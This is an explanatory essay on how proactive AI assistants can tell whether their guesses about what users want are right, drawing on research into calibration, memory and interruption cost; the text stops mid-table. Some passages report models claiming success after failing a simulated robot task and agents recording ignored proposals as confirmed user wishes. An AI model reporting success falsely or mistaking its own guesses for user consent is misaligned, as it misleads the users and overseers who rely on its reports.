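# How an assistant that guesses what its user wants can find out whether it guessed right

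## An assistant that acts on a guess about what its user wants

A proactive assistant is a program that suggests or does things without waiting for a command, because it estimates that its user wants them. For example, an email program might find a dinner invitation in the inbox and add the dinner to the calendar. Researchers in human–computer interaction have worked on such programs since at least the 1990s, often calling them mixed-initiative systems because either the person or the program can start the next step.

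An assistant of this kind acts on an *inferred intent*, an estimate of what the user wants based on indirect evidence such as the text of a message or the user's last few clicks. A *suggestion* is anything the assistant proposes or does because of that estimate. The estimate can be wrong, and the most direct way to find out is to ask the user, but asking takes up some of the time the assistant exists to save. The problem is how the assistant, or the people who build it, can learn how often it guesses right without taking more of the user's time than that knowledge is worth.

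### LookOut

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an early assistant that Microsoft Research built on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar software. Whenever the user opened a message or brought one to the front of the screen, LookOut used the message's header, subject and body to compute the probability that the user would want to look at the calendar or schedule an appointment. It did this with a text classifier, a statistical model trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. The classifier kept learning from what the user did with later mail.

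LookOut could then wait while the user carried on with Outlook by hand, open a short dialogue to ask whether the user wanted help with scheduling, or go ahead with the scheduling. It chose by comparing the probability with two cut-off values, which were set by the expected benefits and drawbacks of each option.

When LookOut acted, it analyzed the message a second time to find a date and time. It interpreted dates relative to the day the message was written, so "tomorrow" in a message from yesterday meant today. It then opened the user's appointment book, filled in an appointment and left it on the screen for the user to correct and save. If it couldn't find a definite day and hour, it showed the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Horvitz draws the general principle that it is better for a program to do less when its guess is uncertain, and do it correctly, because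 the user then has less to undo.

LookOut's design allowed for wrong guesses in both directions. If it did nothing about a message that the user wanted on the calendar, she could click an icon at the edge of the screen to start the scheduling analysis herself. If it offered help and she was busy or not interested, it waited for a time that depended on the probability that she wanted help, made what Horvitz calls a "respectful, apologetic gesture" and disappeared. (In one mode, an animated character offered the help aloud and accepted "nah" or "go away" as a refusal.) Even when LookOut guessed the date wrong, it took the user to roughly the right place in the calendar.

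The paper doesn't report what share of LookOut's offers people wanted, so it doesn't show how often the program guessed right. Horvitz did measure how long several users spent on a message before they turned to the calendar, and he explains in detail how the program should choose given a probability. There is no figure from the market either, because LookOut never shipped. Mutlu notes this in lecture slides on interaction design, but he finds the same pattern in Gmail's event detection and in the entries that Google Calendar adds from email.

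The assistants of 2026 run on large language models. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024), which Horvitz co-wrote, explains that these assistants take on a much wider range of tasks than earlier ones and can spend money or alter files through their connections to other software. LookOut's task, scheduling appointments from email, is still among them. Google's agent Gemini Spark can go through a week of email and put the appointments on the calendar, according to Engadget's *5 clever ways Gemini can automate everyday tasks*. Kim (2026) writes in *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace* that Google designed it to ask before it adds events. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises assistants that "find ways to help before you ask".

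### Four outcomes

Horvitz lays out the decision between acting and holding back as a table with four cells. The user either has the goal that the program infers, which he writes as G, or does not have it, ¬G. The program either takes the action, A, or does not, ¬A. Each combination gets a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the outcome is. For an email-to-calendar assistant the cells look like this:

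| | The user wanted it | The user did not want it |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant acted** | u(A, G): the entry is there and the user did no work | u(A, ¬G): the user has an entry to find and remove |
| **The assistant did not act** | u(¬A, G): the user makes the entry by hand | u(¬A, ¬G): nothing happens, and nothing needed to |

The assistant chooses the row by choosing an action, but the column depends on whether the user has the goal. The assistant can only estimate this as p(G|E), the probability that she has the goal given the evidence E. In LookOut, E was the wording of a message. Opening a dialogue (D) to ask the user adds two possible outcomes, with utility u(D, G) if she wanted the help and u(D, ¬G) if she did not.

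### What "correct" means

It is easy to confuse whether an assistant carried out an action correctly with whether the user wanted it. Suppose an email reads "Dinner at ours on Friday, 7 pm?" and the assistant adds a dinner to the user's calendar for Friday at 7 pm. Anyone who can see the email and the calendar could confirm that the date matches and the entry was saved, but not that the user wanted it there. She may have decided to decline, or she may keep social plans in a paper diary and use this calendar only for work.

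An assistant may do what a user literally asked for and still not give them what they wanted. Bansal and colleagues report a small trial in which they asked Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT to find recent papers that cite an earlier paper. Copilot returned links to the earlier paper itself, which fails even the literal request. ChatGPT returned two papers, although a few hundred cite the work. If those two did cite it, the reply arguably satisfied the wording, since the request seems to have set no minimum, but it was no use to researchers who wanted to see the literature.

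The same paper describes an invented case in which the gap is wider. A user asks an agent to plan a business trip and names the destination, the preferred airlines and the meeting times. The agent treats the trip as a holiday and books scenic flights with several layovers, a luxury resort far from the meeting venue, and guided tours. Every booking could go through correctly, in the right city and on the right airlines, and the user could still miss her meetings. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* gives a household example, in which a person who sets a $100 budget for a new coffee maker does not necessarily want one delivered tomorrow. An assistant that bought one for $95 would stay within the only limit the user stated, but she never asked it to buy anything.

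The user of an assistant like LookOut usually hasn't asked it for anything specific. The dinner email contains a request, but it is from the host to the user. A tester therefore has no instructions to compare the assistant's results with.

A suggestion is *correct* only if it matches what the user wanted in that situation. A calendar entry is incorrect if it has the wrong hour, or if she didn't want an entry at all, even one that has no mistakes. This definition is stricter than Horvitz's G, which covers only whether the user wanted to schedule something or see the calendar, so LookOut could be right about G and still get the day wrong.

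### Labels, questions and signals

A *label* is a record of whether one suggestion was correct. Developers and programs both rely on labels to assess the assistant's guesses, and there are two main ways to get one.

The assistant can find out directly by asking a *question*, either before it acts ("Shall I add this?") or afterwards ("Was this entry right?"). The *question cost* is the time, attention and annoyance that one such question imposes on the user. Questions can have other purposes too. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework that extends the comparison of acting, asking and waiting to language-model agents, lists four things an agent may ask for: a goal, evidence, a preference, or authorization. Gemini Spark's check before it adds an event looks like a request for authorization. A user who grants it usually also confirms that she wants the entry, but a "yes" clicked only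 to dismiss the box is very weak evidence of that.

The other way is to read the user's behaviour. An *implicit signal* is something the user does anyway, such as accepting an entry, editing the hour, undoing the whole thing, or ignoring it, which the assistant treats as a label without asking her. Bansal and colleagues point to music and film recommenders, which use dwell time (how long a person stays with an item) as an implicit signal alongside explicit ratings. Implicit signals don't interrupt the user, but they are ambiguous. An entry left untouched for a week may be exactly what she wanted, or she may not have seen it yet.

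### An invented assistant with known figures

Real assistants rarely come with a full record of how often they are right, so the arithmetic here uses an invented one. It reads a user's email and, over some months, makes 1,000 suggestions, each for a single calendar entry. All the figures below are also invented.

The assistant computes a score for each suggestion, and the scores fall into two groups. Eight hundred suggestions look certain, such as those based on a flight confirmation or a dentist's reminder with a date and time. Two hundred look doubtful, such as those based on a message like "we should have lunch next week, Tuesday maybe?"

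| How the suggestion looks | Suggestions | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 800 | 776 | 24 | 97% |
| Doubtful | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 896 | 104 | 89.6% |

The assistant's *precision* is the share of its suggestions that were correct, here 89.6% overall. More than three quarters of the wrong suggestions are in the doubtful group. The other 24 are among the 800 suggestions that show no outward sign of trouble.

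Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1 suits a general theory, but minutes of the user's time are easier to picture:

- A right entry saves 2 minutes. Without it the user would have to open the calendar, find the day and type in the details.
- A wrong entry costs 10 minutes. She has to notice it, work out where it came from and delete it, and perhaps write to somebody whose invitation she turned down because the evening looked full.
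- A question costs half a minute, whatever the answer.
- Doing nothing counts as 0, because the user is then where she would have been with no assistant at all.

In the table of four outcomes, the top row therefore contains +2 and −10 minutes, and both values in the bottom row are 0. One wrong entry cancels the time saved by five right ones. If the assistant asks first and the user answers truthfully, she gains 1.5 minutes if the answer is "yes" (2 minutes saved, minus half a minute for the question) and loses half a minute if it is "no".

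The 10 minutes depend as much on the assistant's design as on how calendars work. LookOut left its guess on the screen for the user to correct before she saved it, so a bad guess took her a glance and a click or two to fix. *Proactive Service Agents* classes this behaviour as "assist", a mode for information, suggestions and drafts that the user can reject. It is separate from "act", in which the agent uses tools, commits resources or changes something outside the conversation. The invented assistant acts, because its entries go straight onto the calendar unless it asks first. A version that only drafted entries would waste less time on each error but also save less on each success, because the user would have to look at every draft.

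The example simplifies in two ways. It assumes that every wrong entry wastes 10 minutes, but a duplicate birthday takes seconds to delete and a wrong departure time can make someone miss a flight. It also counts only the 1,000 times the assistant suggested something. Some of the messages it passed over will have contained appointments the user wanted. A different measure, *recall*, accounts for those. It is the share of occasions the assistant caught, out of all those when the user wanted help.

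Unlike the reader, the assistant has not been told that 97% of the sure suggestions and 60% of the doubtful ones are right. Its designers can give it rough values for the minutes, and it can get the 800 and the 200 by counting its own suggestions. To fill in the columns for correct and wrong, it would need a label for each suggestion, and at the start it has none.

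## Why the assistant cannot settle the matter by itself

It would save everybody trouble if the assistant could work out the missing labels on its own, by rereading the emails or by checking what it did. There is a short argument that it can't:

1. What the user wanted decides whether a suggestion is correct.
2. The assistant has only indirect evidence of what she wanted.
3. The same evidence fits users who want opposite things.
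4. So no computation on that evidence can tell those users apart, and the evidence that does must come from the user.

The first premise is the definition of a correct suggestion. The second describes what the assistant can access: messages, calendar entries and clicks. The third needs a proof, and considering two users is enough to prove it.

### Two users, one email

Ana and Ruth both receive the email "Dinner at ours on Friday, 7 pm?" from the same friend. Both started using the assistant this morning, and both calendars are empty. Ana wants the dinner on her calendar. Ruth doesn't, because she keeps her social plans in a paper diary that the assistant can't see.

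Let E be all the information the assistant has. E is the same for Ana and Ruth, so any program that uses only E will add the dinner with the same probability, q, for each of them. (If the program leaves nothing to chance, q is 0 or 1.) It is right about Ana with probability q and right about Ruth with probability 1 − q. Averaged over the two women, it is right with probability [q + (1 − q)] / 2 = 1/2. This average doesn't depend on q, so no program that uses only E can do better than chance.

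The odds improve if people like Ana are more common. Suppose 60% of the people who present the evidence E want the entry. The best a program can do with only E is to always add the entry, which is right 60% of the time. But its designers would need to know that more than half of these people want the entry, and E doesn't contain that fact.

The same problem affects precision. In the invented example, 120 of the 200 doubtful suggestions are correct, and overall precision is 89.6%. If a second set of users received exactly the same messages but mostly kept paper diaries, and so wanted only 40 of the 200 doubtful entries, precision for them would be 81.6%. An assistant that estimates its precision from the messages alone must get the same figure for both sets of users, so the figure will be wrong for at least one of them.

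Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this. They consider a classifier whose designers have labelled examples from one setting but only unlabelled examples from another, such as a company with labels from its testers but only emails from its customers. The designers can work out the accuracy in the new setting if and only if their data and assumptions determine p(y|x) there, which in this case is the probability that a customer wants the entry given the message. Collecting more emails without labels doesn't help determine it. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a similar argument for a related statistical problem, where extra unlabelled data describes the inputs more precisely but can't show which of several possible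 labelling patterns applies to them.

Both papers allow for estimates that rest on added assumptions. If the company assumes that customers want what testers wanted whenever they receive the same message, it can reuse the testers' labels and adjust for how common each kind of message is. Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method. Suppose 90% of the suggestions to testers were correct. The method finds the confidence score that 90% of those suggestions exceed, then measures what share of the suggestions to customers exceed it. If 80% do, it predicts a precision of 80%. On standard image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

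But the method would give the same prediction for customers with paper diaries, because their messages and scores look the same. The company also can't tell from the unlabelled data whether its assumption holds. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which two common assumptions, applied to the same data, imply different error rates for every possible classifier.

New evidence can give the assistant a reason to treat Ana differently from Ruth. If the assistant reads Ana's reply, "See you then!", that evidence comes from Ana. If the host writes back "So glad you can make it", the evidence comes through the host, who learned from Ana that she was coming.

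### Reviewing its own work

A language model could reread the dinner email, look at the entry it made and state how confident it is that the user wanted it. If those confidence figures were reliable, perhaps they could replace labels.

A program is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches the rate at which it is right. For example, nine in ten of the suggestions to which it gives 90% should be correct. The invented assistant would be perfectly calibrated if it gave 97% to each sure suggestion and 60% to each doubtful one. But the program computes these percentages from E, like its other outputs, so somebody has to count labels to find the actual rate and compare it with the stated confidence.

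Even a well-calibrated assistant may also be unable to tell which of its suggestions are wrong. An assistant that gave 89.6% confidence to all 1,000 suggestions would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures would not help find the 104 wrong ones. Finding them requires discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. The invented assistant's split into sure and doubtful gives about 0.82.

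*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested self-review on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of demanding software repairs. Three models wrote repairs. For each repair, a second agent built on the same model read the task and the repair, but not the test results, and estimated the probability that the repair worked.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success | AUROC |
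|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident, and their confidence barely distinguished good repairs from bad ones. Agreement between the models wasn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. When asked for predictions before any repair existed, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

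When the team told the reviewer to look for bugs instead of judging whether the repair was correct, GPT's typical gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to 0.30. Fitting a curve from GPT's stated confidence to the known results, a standard technique called Platt scaling, reduced the gap to 0.01. This can fix calibration almost completely, but it requires labels. It also leaves discrimination unchanged, because the curve changes the confidence figures without changing their order.

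Self-review still has some value. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested models on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer models may also judge themselves more accurately.

Self-review seems to pick up how hard a task looks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates this from a more demanding test, using two small untrained agents on simulated household chores. Early in a run, the agents' confidence distinguished easier chores from harder ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.83. When the comparison was between successful and failed runs of the same chore, confidence at the first step scored 0.53 for one agent and 0.40 for the other, which is no better than guessing. An email assistant is in a similar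 position. It may notice that "Tuesday maybe?" is riskier than a flight confirmation, but it can't use that to tell whether it guessed right for Ana or for Ruth, because they have the same email.

### Comparing the action with the instruction

Self-checking works better when it brings in something the user said. Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, describe a method called InferAct that does this. It runs just before an agent takes an action that people have marked as critical, such as clicking "Buy Now", and has two stages:

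- A language model looks at the agent's steps so far and infers what task the agent appears to be carrying out.
- A language model then judges whether completing that inferred task would also fulfil the user's actual instruction. If it wouldn't, the model judges whether the agent is at least on the way there. If the answer is again no, InferAct alerts the user.

In one case, a user asked for white blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches. The agent found some that the seller could cut to size and was about to buy them. Simpler checks approved the purchase. InferAct inferred that the agent was shopping for "a shade that can be custom cut" and flagged the purchase because it would not guarantee the requested size.

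Fang and colleagues tested InferAct on 300 shopping tasks, 300 questions that required searching Wikipedia, and 134 simulated household tasks, with four language models as the detector. It came first in 11 of the 12 combinations of task set and model. On average, it scored 8% above the strongest alternative on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and here measures how well a method tells sound actions from misaligned ones, weighting the two classes equally. But its best score on the shopping tasks was only 0.62, against 0.49 for the best alternative with the same model.

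The alerts are meant to spare the user from checking everything. In a simulation, GPT-4-Turbo played a user who had the right answers and could check at most half of the tasks. After three rounds of its written feedback, the agent's success rate on the shopping tasks rose from 30% to 47.7%. Checking every task raised it to 57%, so limiting the checks reduced the improvement. In a small study with three real people and 100 shopping tasks, success rose from 33% to about 50%.

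These gains depend on the user having given an instruction. Fang and colleagues assume that the instruction is clear and unambiguous, and they leave ambiguous ones to other research. Ruth never gave the email assistant an instruction. It could infer from its own entry that it was "putting Friday's dinner on the calendar", but it could compare this only with its own guess that she wanted the dinner there. The two would match perfectly for both Ruth and Ana.

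### Checking the result

Some assistants can find out whether they succeeded without asking anyone. A coding assistant can run tests, and an assistant filling in a web form can see whether the form accepts the entry. If correctness could always be checked this way, an assistant wouldn't need to know what the user wanted to tell whether it was right.

External checks catch errors that self-review misses. In *From Language to Action* (2026), language models controlled a simulated robot, and the researchers used the simulator to check whether the robot had done what the task required. Claude never failed, but all the other models sometimes reported success after a failure, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial.

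*Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (Su, 2026) describes an agent that has no preset measure of success and instead looks for changes that its own actions cause. In one experiment, the agent had to find which of several factors produced a given result. It needed an average of 2.95 queries to a language model when it could switch factors on and off, and 5.29 when it could only watch them change at random. This is good evidence that an agent can learn the effects of its actions more quickly by experimenting, but the experiment did not examine whether anyone wanted the result.

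An email assistant could experiment in the same way. It could add the dinner, see that Friday evening shows as busy, delete the entry, and see the evening become free again. It would learn what an entry does to a calendar, which is the same for Ana's calendar and Ruth's.

A check against the environment compares the state of the world with a specification, which somebody has to supply. In programming, people often write down what they want as tests, and a program can then run those tests repeatedly to produce labels without further human work. The robot's tasks likewise came with requirements that the simulator could check. But nobody has written a test for whether Ruth wants a dinner on her calendar.

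When the assistant guesses what its user wants, these checks are better at exposing errors than at confirming successes. If the assistant has put the dinner on the wrong Friday, comparing the entry with the email will show the mistake, whatever the user's habits are. If the date is right, the user may still not want the entry. Some of the 104 wrong suggestions in the invented example could be factual errors like the wrong date, and a careful assistant should catch those before it bothers the user.

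### Remembering the user

Ana and Ruth gave the assistant the same evidence partly because it was new to both of them. After a year it might have noticed that Ruth deletes every social entry, or she might have told it about the diary. Its evidence about the two women would then differ, and the third premise would fail for this pair.

The strongest reply to the argument is that the assistant can often rely on what it remembers about Ruth. But it remembers what she did and said, so it still depends on evidence from her, which it collected earlier. That evidence also has to apply to the new situation. Ruth may want one particular dinner on her work calendar because her boss will be there, and a year of deleted entries would wrongly suggest that she doesn't.

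Also, not everything in a user model comes from the user. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a research direction and reports no experiments, points out that the same predicted likelihood can come from a person's own history or from patterns in other people's data. If an assistant puts Ruth's chance of wanting the dinner at 60%, the figure could mean she kept six of her last ten dinner entries, or that 60% of people keep theirs. The assistant learns hardly anything about Ruth in particular from the second.

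Memory can also fill up with the assistant's own guesses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested for this with 160 invented scenarios. In one scenario, an assistant proposes that from now on it will decline cold sales pitches without consulting the user. The user agrees in one version of the conversation, and in another she moves on without responding. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if she agreed, and ask her if she didn't.

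The researchers placed such exchanges in histories of 18 sessions spread over several months and tried four language models with different memory systems. They gave credit only when an agent handled both versions correctly, so an agent that always acted or always asked scored zero. The best combination got 23% of the pairs right. Models given the entire conversation got between 3% and 14%, so forgetting was not the only problem.

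Giving the agents more to remember could make things worse. When the researchers added the text of the assistant's past proposals to one memory system, the share of cases in which the agent carried out a proposal the user had ignored rose from 26% to 53%. They also examined the stored records of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the ignored proposals these agents had kept, 86% to 100% were stored as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

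The email assistant would then treat its own guess as evidence. Suppose it offers to add all of Ruth's dinner invitations to her calendar, she doesn't answer, and it saves the note "Ruth wants dinner invitations on her calendar". When the next invitation comes, the assistant would read this note and become more confident that she wants it added, although she has told it nothing since the first suggestion.

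One comparison in the study supports the claim that computation can't replace evidence. When DeepSeek's model had the text of the proposals but not whether the user had accepted them, letting it reason at length before it acted raised its score only from 4% to 7%. When it also had a record of whether she had accepted them, it scored 43% without the extra reasoning and 73% with it.

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy based on the same principle. Their Grounding Layer keeps a ledger of who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, and checks the ledger before any consequential action. Because the ledger marks which of the assistant's own proposals the user accepted, the assistant is less likely to mistake its own words for the user's. With the full conversation available, the Grounding Layer raised DeepSeek's score from 6% to 56% and a Qwen model's from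 13% to 49%.

The conversations were synthetic, and in the main tests the user either accepted a proposal explicitly or ignored it. But in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the same researchers found that users ignored about 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted 41% only implicitly. The agents they tested responded in much the same way to ignored proposals and implicitly accepted ones.

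### When there is no settled wish

Unlike the users discussed so far, a user may not have decided what she wants. For example, someone who receives the message "we should have lunch next week, Tuesday maybe?" may not have decided whether she wants lunch at all. If she hasn't, there is no fact yet for a label to record, and the assistant can't get one by guessing or by asking her.

Psychologists have argued since at least the 1990s that people often construct their preferences while choosing, rather than recalling ones they already have. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) apply this idea to shopping assistants. They asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. Participants who couldn't answer a question could ask for examples or an explanation.

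None of the 25 participants answered all ten questions directly. When they asked for examples, they stated a preference after seeing them in 85% of cases. When they asked for an explanation, they did so in 75%. The study is small, the purchase was imaginary, and the researchers counted any written answer as a preference. Still, the results suggest that a plain question often comes before the user is ready to answer it, and that the assistant's help in answering can shape the answer.

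The same team built a benchmark around simulated shoppers who begin with only a few preferences and form others during the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start. When it had to talk to a shopper for up to five turns instead, the shopper chose the right item from its recommendations 27.6% of the time. No model got above 56% in any product category. The simulation still assumes that each shopper has a right item, but a real person may not have one, in which case there would be no score to compute.

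An and colleagues describe a different case, in which the user has had plenty of time to decide and still doesn't choose consistently. She may like two options equally well, or her choice may depend on things the assistant can't observe. To the assistant, this looks the same as a preference it hasn't learned yet. One way to tell them apart is to check whether more observations improve its predictions. An and colleagues suggest that if they don't, the assistant should stop asking and either choose the option that is easiest to reverse or alternate between the acceptable ones.

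Because of this objection, the first premise has to be limited to cases where the user has a settled wish. If she has none and the assistant labels its own guess, the label will still be wrong, because it will record a preference that nobody had. Even if the assistant asks "Shall I add lunch on Tuesday?" and the user honestly says yes, she may have made up her mind because of the question. Her answer is a good guide to what to do next, but it doesn't show that the assistant had guessed right before it asked.

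The invented example avoids all this by assuming that each of the 1,000 suggestions was either correct or wrong. That is plausible for a flight confirmation, since almost everyone who books a flight wants to know when it leaves. It is less plausible for the 200 doubtful suggestions, because a real user would have no answer if asked whether some of them were correct.

### No free certainty

An assistant can know something about what its user wants before it asks. The wording of a message is evidence, and so is a failed check or a year of deleted entries. An assistant may have excellent reasons to add a dentist's appointment without telling anyone. Self-review adds a little evidence, and comparison with a stated instruction adds more.

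These give the assistant plenty of evidence, but without further help it can't learn from them whether its guesses are as good as they look. The 97% and 60% in the invented example are counts of labels, and a real assistant with the same scores and the same emails might be right far less often. To find out, it needs evidence that can be traced to the user, or it has to assume that she resembles other people who have already supplied such evidence.

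## What a question costs the user

The invented assistant can get a label for any of its 1,000 suggestions by asking the user, which takes half a minute per question. Asking about all of them would take 500 minutes, a little over eight hours. The half minute is an invented figure, but a real question burdens the user in several ways that vary independently. Suppose Ana is writing a report when a box appears on her screen: "Shall I add Friday's dinner to your calendar?"

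- She reads the question and works out which dinner it means.
- She decides, which may involve checking whether she is free or whether she wants to go.
- She replies, perhaps with one click.
- She goes back to the report and finds her place.
- Until she replies, the assistant waits. Friday evening still looks free, and a colleague could book it.

The effort Ana puts into reading, deciding and replying depends mostly on the question. How hard it is to return to her task depends on what she was doing, and how much harm a delay does depends on how soon the answer matters.

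### Going back to work

Interruptions don't always slow people down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human resources manager who returns from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three batches of 12 emails, one without interruptions and two while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. The supervisor asked about human resources during one of the interrupted batches, and during the other about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

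| Average | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The minutes in the table exclude time spent on the interruptions themselves. By that measure, people finished the emails faster when the supervisor kept interrupting. They made no more errors and were just as polite, though their emails were slightly shorter. Mark and colleagues think people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose, and feel more stress as a result. A designer who timed only Ana's report might therefore conclude that questions help her.

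Working time didn't detectably differ between interruptions on the same subject as the emails and interruptions on a different subject. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a question won't disrupt the user just because it concerns what they are already doing. But each batch lasted only about 20 minutes, and Mark and colleagues couldn't tell whether people would get used to the interruptions or become more stressed.

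The website Frugavo credits this paper with the finding that people take 23 minutes and 15 seconds to return to an interrupted task. The paper contains no such figure, and the experiment didn't time how long people took to return.

In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged which windows 27 Microsoft employees used over two weeks and when email and instant-message alerts arrived. The employees switched to the email program within 15 seconds of 41% of email alerts, and they responded that quickly to 71% of instant-message alerts.

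After switching to email, they took an average of nine and a half minutes to return to any of the programs they had left. If they had responded to the alert at once, they took another 16 and a half minutes to settle back into the suspended work. While away from that work, they opened emails at about seven times their usual rate. The times varied enormously, so these averages probably include a few very long absences.

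The alert accounts for only part of those minutes. Iqbal and Horvitz assumed that an alert caused a switch if the switch came within 15 seconds. People who switched later, apparently by their own choice, took about as long to resume their work. Everyone the researchers interviewed also said they habitually stopped work to look at email without any alert. According to Gallup, Mark found that people are as likely to interrupt themselves as to be interrupted. Some of the people in the log would have left their work a few minutes later anyway, and some of what they did in their inboxes was presumably useful.

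How the calendar assistant delivers a question may matter as much as the question itself. Ana can answer a question in a small box without leaving her report, but an emailed question takes her to her inbox, where other messages are waiting. Iqbal and Horvitz also found that people returned sooner to windows that were still mostly visible than to those covered by other windows. This is only a correlation, but it is some reason to prefer a box that leaves the report in view.

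### Choosing the moment

The same question costs Ana more in the middle of a difficult paragraph than between two tasks. In 2003, Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, described how a program could estimate the difference. They first asked users how many dollars they would pay to avoid a given interruption, such as a phone call or a visual alert, in each of several situations. The program then estimated which situation the user was in and averaged the costs:

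ECI = Σⱼ p(Aⱼ | E) × u(D, Aⱼ)

ECI is the expected cost of interruption. Aⱼ is a possible state of the user, such as concentrating alone or talking to someone in the office, and p(Aⱼ | E) is its probability given the evidence E. u(D, Aⱼ) is the cost to her of interruption D in that state.

The half minute in the invented example could be an average of this kind. Suppose Ana loses 0.25 minutes to a question between tasks and 1.5 minutes to one when she is concentrating, which is 20% of the time. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5 minutes. If she has been typing steadily in one document and the assistant estimates a 90% chance that she is concentrating, the expected loss rises to almost 1.4 minutes.

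Horvitz and Apacible's program used evidence that included typing, mouse movements, switches between programs and calendar appointments. A microphone could detect conversation, and a camera could detect whether the user was looking at the screen. To train the program, users watched video of themselves at work and marked whether an interruption at each point would have had a low, medium or high cost. Five hours of one user's video produced 9,384 labelled two-second segments.

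This method needs information from the user before it can predict how much a question will disrupt her. In *BusyBody*, Horvitz, Koch and Apacible collected it more directly, with a program that occasionally asked users during a training phase how interruptible they were. Those questions were interruptions too, which the designers had to accept in order to reduce interruptions later.

The assistant can wait for a better moment to ask, but then the answer comes later. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani experimented with bounded deferral in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (2005), where a program holds a message back for no longer than a set limit. The right limit depends on how urgent the question is. A question about Friday's dinner can probably wait from Monday morning until lunchtime, unless a colleague is trying to book Friday evening.

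### Charging for the question itself

Many evaluations of language-model assistants simply count questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, charge one unit for each question and add surcharges for questions that are hard to read or that the assistant didn't need to ask. For one question, the formula is:

cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is readability, from 0 to 20, and v is the question's value, from 0 to 10. A question therefore costs between 1 and 3 units, and the cost of a conversation is the sum over its questions. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, gives both scores. The readability score depends on whether the question is clear, short and easy to answer, and asks for only one thing. The value score is high only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the assistant can't look it up, the task needs it and the user can supply it. The model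 scores the question without access to the user's reply, so v measures how useful the question looked when the assistant asked it.

Suppose the judge scores "Shall I add Friday's dinner to your calendar?" 16 out of 20 for readability and 8 out of 10 for value. The readability surcharge is 1 − 16/20 = 0.2, the value surcharge is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, and the question costs 1.4 units. If the assistant instead wrote "Confirm creation of inferred event object?", readability might drop to 8, raising the cost to 1.8 units. "What day is the dinner?" is easier to read and might score 18, but the day is already in the email, so with a value of 1 the question would cost 2 units.

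These units can be used to compare questions or assistants, but nobody has measured how many seconds of Ana's time 1.4 units represents. The formula also leaves out what she was doing when the question arrived and how long the assistant waited.

Zhang and colleagues set the size of the surcharges first and then checked them against human judgement. Two professional annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations in which the assistant had asked the same number of questions but the costs differed by at least half a unit. Excluding ties, the annotators found the higher-cost conversation more tiring 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In another 60 pairs, the number of questions differed, and the annotators found the conversation with more questions more tiring only 62.5% of the time.

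Most of the agreement came from the value score, which alone matched the annotators' overall judgements 73.6% of the time. Reading effort alone matched them 57.3% of the time, too close to chance to count as evidence. But the paired conversations hardly differed in readability, so this was a poor test of whether awkward wording tires people. The annotators were also reading other people's conversations, so the questions didn't interrupt any work of their own.

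### Limiting the number of questions

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when an assistant may ask only a few questions. They gave eight language models customer service tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another model, GPT-5.5, played the customers. It began with a general request and gave details only when the assistant asked. One simulated shopper, for example, asked for "milks & creams" without at first mentioning the dietary requirements, package size or price limit. The limit on questions, which the researchers call an interruption budget, applied only to optional ones. The assistant could still carry out identity checks and other steps that company policy required.

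The reward is a score for how well the assistant completed the task. With no limit it averaged 49.4 out of 100.

| Most questions allowed | Questions asked, on average | Attention cost saved | Reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
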